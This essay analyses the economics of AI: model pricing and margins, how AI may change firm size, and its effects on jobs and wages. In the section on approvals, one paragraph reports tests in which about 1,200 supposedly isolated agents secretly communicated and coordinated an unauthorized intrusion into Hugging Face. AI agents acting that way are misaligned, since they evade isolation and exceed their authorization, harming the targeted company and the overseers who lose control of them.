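| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
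| Revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The loss includes about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Computing was a larger expense. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, while spending on computing and infrastructure rose by about $4.3 billion, or roughly 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

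Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Long contracts protect Anthropic from the current chip shortage, but if chips become plentiful, it will be paying old prices while newer rivals pay less.

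The margin on serving models is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that answers customers' requests. Sacra's ratio implies a margin of 42 per cent for the third quarter, but the ratio also includes spending on training and research, so the serving margin should be higher. Before the filing, the data company PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44 per cent for the second quarter. The filing implies 52 per cent for that quarter, even with computing for training and research included. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company that Wing cites, put the serving margin at about 70 per cent by mid-2026, up from 38 per cent a year earlier.

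Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives an even higher margin of 85 per cent. If that were the margin on serving all customers in the first half of 2026, $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing would have gone to serving them, and the other $6.5 billion to training, research and other uses.

An AI company can have high serving margins and still make little profit, because when its model loses half its market share in twelve weeks, it has to pay for the next one. Competition can therefore push the gain into research spending, so that customers get a better model with little change in price. OpenAI's shareholders have in effect subsidized its customers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors investment newsletter that relies on press reports of the accounts, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34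 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing.

Investors expect this to change. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its present rate, and gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent to justify a valuation of $965 billion.

### Chips, power and customers

A complement to AI becomes more valuable when AI gets cheaper, and its owner can charge more if nobody else can supply it. Chip makers have done best so far. Wing gives gross margins of 74.9 per cent for Nvidia and 67.7 per cent for TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. The memory maker SK hynix had an operating margin of 76 per cent. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was 15 per cent before deducting stock-based pay and the charitable charges.

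Power has become scarce too. In much of the eastern United States, the auction price paid to generators for promising to be available rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day to $333.44 in four auctions. This barely affects the price of a token, because a megawatt runs about 700 H100 chips, counting the rest of the servers and the cooling, and at $2.29 an hour each they rent for about $38,000 a day. But each month's wait for a grid connection costs more than $1.1 million in lost rent per megawatt, so the owner of a site with power can charge a lot for it. Rents for data centers in Northern Virginia have roughly doubled since 2022.

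A shortage ends when suppliers build enough. Wing compares AI with internet capacity. The price of that capacity fell from about $1,200 to under $1 per unit while traffic kept doubling, and its owners kept none of the gain. Memory makers have also tended to overbuild after periods of high profit.

Private data can give a firm a longer-lasting advantage. Suppose an insurer has a million old claims that would cost $50 each for people to study, and the lessons would save it $10 million a year. The study would cost $50 million and take five years to pay back. If AI can read each claim for $1, the study costs $1 million and pays back in about five weeks. A competitor with the same AI but no such records can't do this. If a competitor has similar records, both firms end up passing the saving on to customers.

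Access to customers is valuable for a similar reason. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, reportedly lost 23 cents on each dollar of sales in the quarter to January 2026, after paying for the models it resold. By April it was earning a small gross profit because its own model handled about 80 per cent of requests. It could switch models because the users were its own customers. Fin, the customer service company that Salesforce bought, charges 99 cents for each request it resolves. If the AI costs Fin 40 cents per request and that cost halves, Fin's margin rises from 59 cents to 79, until a rival offers the same service for less.

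Open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than closed models of the same measured ability, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Trust in familiar companies may explain why many customers pay about eight times as much for closed models. Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers may worry about privacy or support, or that benchmarks miss real differences in quality.

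### Can richer buyers purchase a lead?

On GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode costs about $14 for each hour it saves, and Ultrafast costs about $123 for each further hour. An office worker whose time costs $40 an hour would therefore stop at Fast, while a lawyer who bills $400 an hour would pay for Ultrafast. To be worth its price, the $500 subscription that includes Ultrafast on the best model has to save the lawyer 75 minutes a month, but it has to save someone who earns $15 an hour more than 33 hours.

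Large companies can also spend more on AI for each employee. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, or about $75,000 in a working year, which is more than many small firms pay a programmer. But a two-person company pays the same list price per token as Apple and needs no machines of its own. Having slower AI mainly hurts a company when it is racing a competitor with faster AI for the same customer.

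In August, a firm that OpenAI turned away could not buy Ultrafast at any price. Business customers gained access within weeks, but the premium for speed has fallen unevenly. Anthropic cut the premium on its fast mode by two thirds in three months, while OpenAI will raise Ultrafast back up to six times the standard price in March 2027.

The index that fell by 71 per cent a year holds speed constant, so it gives a rough idea of how far poorer buyers are behind richer ones. At that rate, a service that now costs twice the standard price would fall to today's standard price in about seven months, and one that costs six times the standard price would do so in about 17 months. Applying this rate to Ultrafast is a guess, because it is much faster than nearly all the models used to build the index. By the time prices had fallen that far, richer buyers would have something better, so poorer buyers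 would still be months behind.

A worsening shortage could lengthen the delay. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a given model grows 3.4-fold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though it calls its demand figures highly uncertain. It expects prices for the best models to rise, and buyers who can't pay them to move to smaller models. It also expects those smaller models to soon match what the best ones do now.

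## Do firms become larger or smaller?

A firm can use AI to do more of its own work or to buy more from other firms. Its choice affects how large it grows, and economists have had a theory of that choice since 1937.

### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why people work in firms when they could sell each piece of work to whoever pays most. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices, bargain and agree a separate contract for every deal. An employer instead makes one contract with each worker, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

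Coase then asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. His main answer was that managing gets harder as a firm takes on more work, and managers start to put people and materials to the wrong uses. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more task inside the firm costs as much as buying it on the market.

Suppose a furniture maker needs dozens of services, such as payroll, deliveries and a website. It costs $1,000 per service to find a supplier, bargain and check the contract. If the firm does the work itself, managing the first service costs $100, the second $200, and so on, because the owner's attention is limited. The eleventh would cost $1,100 to manage, so the firm does ten itself and buys the rest.

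| | Cost of using the market, per service | Rise in managing cost with each service | Services done inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | $100 | 10 |
| AI halves the cost of using the market | $500 | $100 | 5 |
| AI halves the cost of managing | $1,000 | $50 | 20 |
| AI halves both | $500 | $50 | 10 |
| AI cuts market costs by 80% and managing costs by 50% | $200 | $50 | 4 |

Coase noted that the telephone helps a manager run distant offices but also helps a buyer call distant suppliers, so its effect on firm size depends on whether the cost of managing or the cost of buying falls more. AI can both supervise work and search for suppliers, so its effect on firm size can't be predicted from theory alone.

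### Agents that buy and sell

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, lists nearly the same costs as Coase did, and argues that AI agents could cut them: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. Suppose a firm needs a $400 translation, and an employee would spend four hours at $50 an hour collecting quotes. The search would add $200, so the firm may prefer to have its own staff do the translation. If an agent can collect 30 quotes for $2, buying outside becomes attractive even for small jobs.

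An agent can also bargain more patiently than a person. Human negotiators want to finish because their time is scarce, but an agent needs only computing power, so it can start early, negotiate with many suppliers at once and keep going for months.

Speed could weaken another of Coase's reasons for having employees. A buyer who can't predict next year's needs may sign a long contract, leave the details open and direct the work as it goes along, which is close to employing someone. If agents could write a new contract within minutes whenever the buyer's needs changed, the buyer would have less reason to sign a long, open-ended one.

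Speed helps in a negotiation only if both sides use agents. Suppose a deal takes ten rounds, with each side writing 500 tokens per round. At 60 tokens per second, two agents finish in under three minutes. If the seller is a person who answers once a day, the deal takes ten days, however fast the buyer's agent is. A firm can order its own departments to use agents, but it can't order its suppliers to. Fast AI may therefore lower the cost of coordinating inside firms before it lowers the cost of trading between them.

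Markets full of agents also have problems. When applying for a job or bidding for a contract takes almost no effort, buyers receive far more offers than they can sort. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare. A shopping platform's agent may steer customers towards the products the platform prefers. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, note that economists once expected the internet to even out prices, but it largely didn't. They treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

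### Many suppliers and one shared connection

A firm that buys from many suppliers has to make their work fit together. If 20 suppliers' systems all connect directly to one another, there are 190 connections to maintain, and a 21st supplier adds 20 more. Klein and Wieczorek expect AI agents to connect through one shared standard instead. Twenty suppliers would then need 20 connections, and each new supplier would add one.

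Checking the work then becomes the main cost. They write the cost of checking one task as

checking cost = b × k^γ + d × q × k²

Here k is the number of suppliers, b and d are prices, γ is below 1 if the firm can reuse the same tests, and q is the share of suppliers whose results must agree with one another. If b and d are $1, γ is one half and a task involves nine suppliers, checking costs $3 when their results are independent and $43.50 when half of them must agree. Buying from many small suppliers would therefore suit research or marketing better than a bank's ledger, where every entry must match the others.

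Whether firms grow or shrink also depends on how quickly knowledge changes. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to keep up with changes in tax law. A firm that does this itself pays the full amount, while a specialist with 200 clients can spread the cost across them at $1,000 each. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect firms to get smaller in fields such as law, medicine and software. In logistics, manufacturing and routine processing, where methods change slowly, they expect AI to help managers run larger firms.

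They also expect a few enormous companies to run the shared systems while thousands of specialists do the work, which would squeeze mid-sized firms. The typical firm could then shrink while the largest firms grow. They have not tested the model on real firms. Salesforce's purchases of Fin and Cresta show that a large company can buy the specialists, even in fast-changing software.

### Copying the best manager

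In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AIs do all the work, including management. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what 200,000 employees are doing, but copies of an AI version of him could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers and all pursue the same plan. The company could also copy its best engineers, or an entire team that works well together.

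Firms would also lose less knowledge between layers of management. In an older model of hierarchy that Klein and Wieczorek discuss, each layer of managers passes on only part of what it hears. Five layers preserve 59 per cent of the information if each passes on 90 per cent, and 95 per cent if each passes on 99. Patel expects copies of one AI to share what they know with almost no loss, so the firm could add layers while the owner still knew what was happening in it.

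Patel borrows a question from Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. Patel expects firms to become much larger because an automated firm could be copied.

Patel doesn't expect one firm to take over the economy. A firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses correct them slowly but without bias. Shareholders would also know very little compared with the AIs running their company. He is only 25 per cent sure of this picture, which assumes that AIs can do basically anything a person can.

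Patel's argument is weaker if every firm can rent the same AI manager, because copying then gives large firms no talent that small ones lack. A large firm would still have an advantage if its copies worked together better than copies spread across many small firms.

### Why a small improvement could produce giant firms

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn that last possibility into a model. They separate competence, which is how well a worker does tasks, from coordination, which is how well a worker helps others work together. Workers can be people or copies of an AI, and a firm can mix them. In their main example,

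output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

L is the firm's competence, m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. If c is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because workers spend more time keeping one another informed.

Competence depends on the mix of skills. Suppose coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Either type alone has a competence of 1.8, because a weak skill limits the value of a strong one. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. Workers therefore sort into mixed teams, and a human team can beat an AI that is better on average than each of its members. Firms also bid for people who are poor at both tasks but good at coordinating, because these people raise everyone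 else's output.

The number of workers at which output per worker peaks is

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

| Average coordination (c) | Best size |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.85 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

This formula does not include competence, so if AI gets better at tasks but no better at coordinating, a firm with the same mix of workers produces more at the same size. But better AI can shrink firms by changing the mix. Suppose a firm employs 11 people with coordination of 0.85, and an AI with coordination of 0.65 becomes good enough at the tasks to replace half of them. Average coordination falls to 0.75, and the best size falls to six, with three people and three AIs.

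Once the AI coordinates better than people do, the effect reverses. A larger firm gains more from good coordination, so it uses more AI, which raises its average coordination and lets it grow further. When c passes 1, there is no best size. If one firm is 1,000 times as large as another and both have already divided their work finely, each worker in the larger firm produces 29 per cent less than one in the smaller firm when c is 0.95, but 41 per cent more when c is 1.05. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore let one giant AI firm undercut all the small ones in a very large market.

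The giant firm may later cut its workforce again. As coordination keeps improving, fewer AI copies can produce everything customers will buy.

The jump depends on strong assumptions. Imas and colleagues assume that firms can rent any number of AI copies at a constant price, although fast capacity is now so scarce that suppliers ration it. They also assume that the gains from size never run out and that the market is big enough to use them. In a small market, human firms can survive. Finally, they assume that a rival could replace the whole industry at once, so even a giant firm only breaks even. In practice, they expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent such a takeover.

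The model also leaves out half of Coase's comparison, because its firms can rent AI but can't buy parts of their work from one another. If copies of an AI could coordinate as well across two companies as inside one, they would not need to belong to the same firm. The case for giant firms therefore depends on AIs coordinating well and on something, such as secrecy or liability, making them coordinate better under one owner.

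Today's agents are far from the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ord that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. By this estimate, ten agents produce three to five times as much as one, but the jump would require them to produce more than ten times as much.

They caution that this estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. If ten agents produce four times as much as one, they can finish a job of fixed size in a quarter of the time, using 2.5 times the tokens. Fast mode offers similar terms. For a customer in a hurry, a team of agents can be worth using long before it becomes the cheapest option.

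### When approval is the slow step

Suppose a new product needs 20 handoffs between departments, each with five minutes of AI work and a two-hour wait for a manager's approval. The whole process takes 41 hours 40 minutes. AI that is 14 times as fast saves about an hour and a half. Dropping the approvals saves 40 hours. The faster AI makes much difference only after that, when it cuts the remaining 100 minutes to about seven.

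Managers also have limited attention. If a manager takes three minutes to check a purchase order, an agent that prepares 20 an hour keeps one manager fully occupied, and an agent 14 times as fast would need 14 managers. At $100 an hour each, they cost $1,400 an hour, so a firm that requires human approval may not be able to use fast agents cheaply.

The cost of removing approval is the damage from mistakes the managers would have caught. Suppose 1 per cent of orders go wrong, the firm then loses the full amount, and managers catch 80 per cent of the bad ones. Checking is worthwhile when

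order value × error rate × share of errors caught > manager's time + cost of the wait

For $500 orders, a check saves $4 on average and costs $5 of a manager's time. If the firm stops checking, it saves $1,400 an hour in salaries and loses an extra $1,120 an hour to bad orders. For $1,000 orders, it would lose an extra $2,240 an hour, so it should keep the managers. Checking breaks even at $625 per order if orders don't have to wait for it, but at $5,625 if each order waits two hours at a cost of $20 an hour. The more a delay costs, the larger the decisions a firm will let its agents make without a check.

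These error rates are made up, but the software company that He and colleagues studied made a similar choice. It let more code through without human review, and quality did not obviously suffer.

Averages also don't show the risk of relying on copies of one AI manager. If 1,000 human managers each have a 1 per cent chance of making a certain bad decision, about ten will make it. If 1,000 copies of one AI manager face the same situation, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them make it and a 99 per cent chance that none do. The average loss is the same, but a firm using the copies could be ruined in a day because all the mistakes would happen together.

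Agents can also coordinate to do things their owners do not want. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages. They then coordinated an unauthorized 700-agent intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 194 hours, or about 24 working days, to read all the messages.

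Competition may push firms to drop approval anyway. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum that is explicitly not a prediction, describes how this might happen. People first watch the automated work closely, then approve only its overall design, and companies that automate slowly lose on price. The largest companies know the most about which methods work, so they grow into conglomerates until regulators break them up. Many countries in the story still require human directors, but the directors increasingly let AI do their work.

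### Many new firms, few new employers

Americans are starting businesses at a high rate. They filed 501,609 applications in October 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) counts that as the seventh month in a row above half a million. *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Citadel Securities note that counted 5.6 million applications in 2025, up 24 per cent since ChatGPT appeared. Applications rose most in the industries most exposed to AI, which suggests that AI contributed, but they had also jumped in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

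An application is only a plan to do business. The US Census Bureau expects 27,867 of October's applications, or about one in 18, to lead to a business with a payroll within a year. The rest may become one-person businesses or never open.

Better evidence that AI helps small firms start comes from China. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses company registrations to the end of 2024 to compare places that had more AI skills before ChatGPT's release with places that had fewer. The number of new firms rose sharply in the places with more AI skills, and the increase accounted for 6 per cent of all new firms in the country. Small firms made up the entire increase, while fewer large firms started. The new firms also had less capital and smaller founding teams, and the effect was strongest among first-time founders. The records end before companies sold the strongest models at several speeds, so they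 show the effect of having AI rather than of having faster AI.

Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning that found AI-native start-ups (those that use AI heavily) employ 25 per cent fewer people than other start-ups founded at the same time, with fewer managers and entry-level staff. This fits the first stage of Imas and colleagues' model, in which AI is good at tasks but poor at coordinating. It also fits Coase's theory if the start-ups buy more of their work from outside.

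The best-known examples are more extreme. Klein and Wieczorek mention Midjourney, an image-generation company with an estimated $200 million in revenue and fewer than 40 employees, or more than $5 million per employee. They also mention WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014, so a tiny firm could reach a vast market well before generative AI. Both companies are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens when someone starts a small firm with AI.

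Revenue per employee can mislead even when the figures are right. Suppose a firm with ten employees has revenue of $10 million and pays $8 million of it to AI companies and contractors. Its revenue per employee is $1 million. A firm with 50 employees that has the same revenue and does all its own work has revenue of $200,000 per employee. After outside costs, both firms have $200,000 per employee left. The first firm has moved work outside, so its higher revenue per employee doesn't necessarily mean its employees are more productive.

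Headcount, by contrast, can understate a firm's size. Imas and colleagues count AI copies as part of a firm's size, so a company with 50 people and 5,000 agents is large in their model but small in official statistics. They recommend tracking what firms spend on AI alongside their payroll.

The number of new firms is also a poor measure of concentration, which depends on how sales are divided among firms. If 500,000 new one-person businesses each sold $20,000 a year, their combined sales would be $10 billion, less than Salesforce's quarterly revenue. Older evidence suggests that sales were becoming more concentrated in large firms. A 2020 study by Autor and others, cited by Klein and Wieczorek, found that "superstar" firms gained market share with relatively few employees. Babina and colleagues' findings on AI in the 2010s also suggest growing concentration, but both studies predate cheap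 AI models that firms can rent.

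## What happens to jobs and wages?

A firm that needs less work to make each unit of a product may still employ as many people if customers buy enough additional units. Economists break jobs into tasks to predict when that will happen.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by whichever people or machines have the advantage in it. When AI takes over a task, firms need fewer people for it. If competition then lowers the product's price, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. Firms also invent new tasks over time.

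Suppose a unit of software takes 100 hours of work and costs $10,000 to produce, including $8,000 in wages. AI halves the hours. Ignoring what the AI costs, the unit now costs $6,000, and competition cuts the price by the same 40 per cent. Then

change in employment = 0.5 × 0.6^(−elasticity)

where 0.5 is the remaining share of the hours, 0.6 is the remaining share of the price, and the elasticity is that of demand for software. The table starts from 100 units and 10,000 hours.

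| Price elasticity of demand | Units sold | Hours of work | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 6,455 | down 35% |
| 1 | 167 | 8,333 | down 17% |
| 1.5 | 215 | 10,758 | up 8% |
| 2 | 278 | 13,889 | up 39% |

Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.36. We can't use the estimates for tokens to place software in this table, because tokens are only a small part of what a software customer pays for.

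Competition protects jobs if customers respond strongly to price, because rivals who copy a firm's methods end its extra profit and push prices down. If software firms instead kept most of the saving and cut the price by only 10 per cent, then at an elasticity of 1.5 employment would fall by 41 per cent rather than rise by 8 per cent.

AI that is only slightly cheaper than people is bad for workers, because it takes their tasks without lowering prices much. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation could be good for workers only if it vastly outperforms them. If the AI in the example cost $3,800 per unit, the price would fall by 2 per cent and employment by almost half.

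New tasks are harder to predict. A 2024 study by Autor and others, cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), found that machines have displaced work faster in the last forty years and that new kinds of work have sometimes failed to make up for the loss.

Pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Autor and Thompson, which found that when machines take over an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise and pays better, but that pay falls when they take over the expert tasks. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks, who work with the same accounts. US government projections to 2034 show employment rising by 5 per cent for accountants and falling by 6 per cent for bookkeeping clerks. A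 clerk mostly records transactions, while an accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client and carries legal responsibility for the audit.

### People as the delay

So far the example has depended only on cost. Speed gives firms a separate reason to remove people from a process, because every later step has to wait for them to finish.

Suppose an online lender's AI assesses a loan application in two minutes. A clerk paid $30 an hour then checks it for four minutes, which costs $2. The clerk works office hours, so the average application waits ten hours. If 5 per cent of applicants borrow elsewhere in the meantime, and each loan earns the lender $300, the wait costs $15 per application. The lender should keep the check only if it prevents losses of more than $17 per application.

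A worker who competes with a cheaper machine can accept lower pay, but that doesn't help this clerk, because the wait would still cost $15 even if the clerk worked for nothing. When the lender took five days to reach a decision, the clerk accounted for only a twelfth of the wait, so removing the check would have made little difference.

The lender can reach this point without a fast tier. Ordinary AI is already quick enough to make people the slowest step in a lot of office work, so paying for more speed should eliminate few additional jobs. Work such as phone support is an exception, because customers notice a delay of seconds.

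Delay can also create jobs. If 40 loan applications arrive each evening and the wait for approval costs the lender $15 per application, it loses $600 a night. A second clerk on an eight-hour night shift costs $240, so a lender that won't let AI approve loans by itself would hire one.

A firm deciding whether to replace a person has to compare more than wages with the price of AI. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, add the cost of risk to both sides. In their model, a firm lowers its cost by giving a task to AI whenever

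cost of AI + cost of AI's risks < cost of the person + cost of the person's risks

AI can make errors, break rules and damage the firm's reputation. Workers make errors too, and they can fall ill or leave. AI also has a fixed development cost, which the firm spreads over every use of the system.

Suppose an insurer pays staff $20 to handle each claim, and their mistakes cost another $5 per claim on average. An AI system costs $1 million to set up and $2 per claim to run, and its mistakes cost $20 per claim. With 100,000 claims, AI would cost $32 per claim and staff $25, so the insurer should keep its staff. With a million claims, AI would cost $23 per claim, so the insurer should switch. If slow handling by staff also drove customers away, at a cost of more than $7 per claim, the smaller insurer should switch too.

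In the basic version of the model, the whole task goes to the cheapest option, so a small fall in AI's cost can move the task from people to AI all at once. But Banerjee and colleagues consider one organization at a time. They don't model new tasks or the effect on wages and employment across the economy.

### The person at the bottleneck

A person who does the one step that AI can't do may become more valuable if the quality of each step multiplies the value of the others. Gans and Goldfarb analyse such jobs in *O-Ring Automation*, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat, whose performance is worth much less than a good one.

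In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on the others. Suppose a job has five tasks and the worker has ten hours. Each task scores 0.4 for every hour the worker spends on it, and the value of the job is the five scores multiplied together. A machine scores 0.8 on any task, the same as the worker scores in two hours.

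| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.64 |
| 5 | – | 0.33 |

The job becomes six times as valuable when the machine does three tasks and the worker does two, even though the machine is no better at its tasks than the worker was. If the machine did all five, the value would fall back to where it started. The example exaggerates the gain, because few tasks become five times better when someone spends five times as long on them.

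Common measures of a job's exposure to AI add up the tasks that AI could do, so a job with three of its five tasks automated looks 60 per cent lost. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another, and that workers' income can rise when only some of their tasks are automated.

Firms may have to automate several tasks together or none. One possible reason, given in *Workflows and Automation*, is that people often get better at one task by doing a related one, so they keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in such a group changes output very little, and automating the rest changes it much more. There is some evidence of grouping in practice. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the steps AI performs tend to occur in unbroken chains, and that AI does less of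 a job when the steps it could do are scattered. Switching between AI and a person can add a wait, so faster AI should strengthen the tendency to group AI steps together.

Whether the remaining worker earns more depends on how many others can do the same work. Suppose a programmer spends six hours writing a feature and four reviewing it, and sells four features a week at $1,000 each. If AI does the writing, the programmer can review ten features a week and earn $10,000. But unless good reviewers remain scarce, other programmers will do the same and the price may fall towards $400, at which the programmer would again earn $4,000 a week.

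Most of this gain doesn't require fast AI. An agent that writes code overnight frees the same six hours as one that takes five minutes. Speed raises the programmer's output only if the programmer would otherwise have to wait.

The person at the bottleneck may also have to work harder. In *Working at the Speed of AI* (Schultz, 2026), a philosopher describes a friend who codes with AI every day and feels he works more than before, because he can now take on many more changes. Schultz compares this with Marx's account of factory workers who had to keep up with their machines. The essay is based on an anecdote, but it fits the queue arithmetic, in which a faster AI model creates more work for its reviewer.

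### Does the price of AI cap wages?

If AI can do exactly the same work as a person, nobody has to pay the person more than the AI costs. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, writes this as

highest wage = λ × k × r

Here r is the hourly rent of a chip, k is the number of chip-hours an AI agent needs to do one hour of work, and λ is the number of agent-hours that match one hour of the person's work. If a chip costs $2 an hour and k and λ are both 1, the cap is $2 an hour. Zhu's examples range from 5 cents, for work that a small model does well, to $10, where the chip costs $5 and the person is twice as productive as the agent.

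Firms pay AI companies' prices rather than chip rents, so the cap on wages is higher. If the earlier chain of 200,000 tokens, which costs $8 on Claude Fable 5.2, replaced two hours of work, the cap would be $4 an hour. Few people in rich countries would work for that, and many employers couldn't legally offer it, so people would stop doing that work.

This formula assumes that the employer doesn't care whether a person or an AI does the work, which can be false when speed matters. A firm that needs the result in ten minutes might pay six times as much for Ultrafast, which would raise the cap to $24 an hour. But no person can deliver two hours of work in ten minutes, so the higher cap wouldn't lead the firm to hire anyone.

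Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also advises Anthropic, extends the argument to the whole economy in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Machines then take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy. People may keep some other work, such as crafts or hospitality, but their pay is less than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate that work too.

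Wages don't collapse in Restrepo's model. Output grows in step with computing power, so each unit of computing keeps its value, and so does the human work that saves computing. But workers' share of income shrinks. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing and machines supply another 100, workers earn half of all income. Once machines supply 9,900, workers earn 1 per cent, although their pay is the same. Zhu's cap, by contrast, falls whenever chips get cheaper or agents need fewer of them, whereas Restrepo assumes that the computing each kind of work requires eventually stops falling.

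Korinek and Suh are less hopeful about the transition. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), they define AGI as AI that can do any work people do. In their model, wages first rise with automation because it makes the economy more productive, then fall as machines displace more workers. Investment in new machines pushes wages up again. If there is a limit to how complex tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save. Workers avoid this only if enough very hard tasks remain. Slowing automation could raise wages, but output losses would grow over time.

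Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if production needs scarce inputs such as land as well as labor, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and human wages could fall below what a person needs to live.

In *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian reply to Restrepo that some work is valuable because a person does it, as in sport. They also doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would make workers better off. Full automation may also take a long time. They cite an estimate that, for visual tasks computers can already do, people would still be worth employing for decades even if automation costs halved every year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that moving around and handling objects can take far more computing than mathematics, so people could keep essential physical jobs, and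 a share of income, for a long time.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that pay in the remaining jobs can be a misleading measure of how workers as a whole are doing. If 100 jobs paying $50,000 each shrink to five paying $100,000 each, average pay doubles while total pay falls by 90 per cent.

The Anthropic Institute published scenarios by Korinek and colleagues that run to 2030 and have no assigned probabilities. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five managers, professionals, and sales and office staff is unemployed. Pay in those occupations is 11.5 per cent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all others, such as construction, is 34 per cent higher.

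### Can firms automate too much?

Laid-off workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, even if they all foresee the problem.

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI does the same work for $30. A laid-off worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay through other work or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. Each layoff then saves the firm $70 a day and reduces the industry's sales by $35 a day. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that lays off the worker loses only $5 of those sales.

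Suppose also that fitting AI to a task costs almost nothing for the easiest tasks and $100 a day for the hardest. Each firm automates until the cost of fitting AI to the next task equals the saving from automating it minus the firm's own lost sales.

| Firms in the industry | Lost sales each firm bears per replacement | Share of work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.00 | 35% |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% |
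| 7 | $5.00 | 65% |
| Very many | close to $0 | 70% |

The firms' combined profit is highest at 35 per cent automation, but when there are many firms, they automate twice that much. Workers lose pay and owners lose profit. No firm gains by holding back alone, since it would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. A tax of $30 on each worker replaced would bring the seven firms back to 35 per cent. A tax on profits or a universal basic income would not, because neither changes what a firm gains from replacing one more worker.

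The problem gets worse when AI also produces more than the worker it replaces. Each firm then automates partly to take customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all firms do it. Fast AI could have this effect wherever customers choose the quickest supplier.

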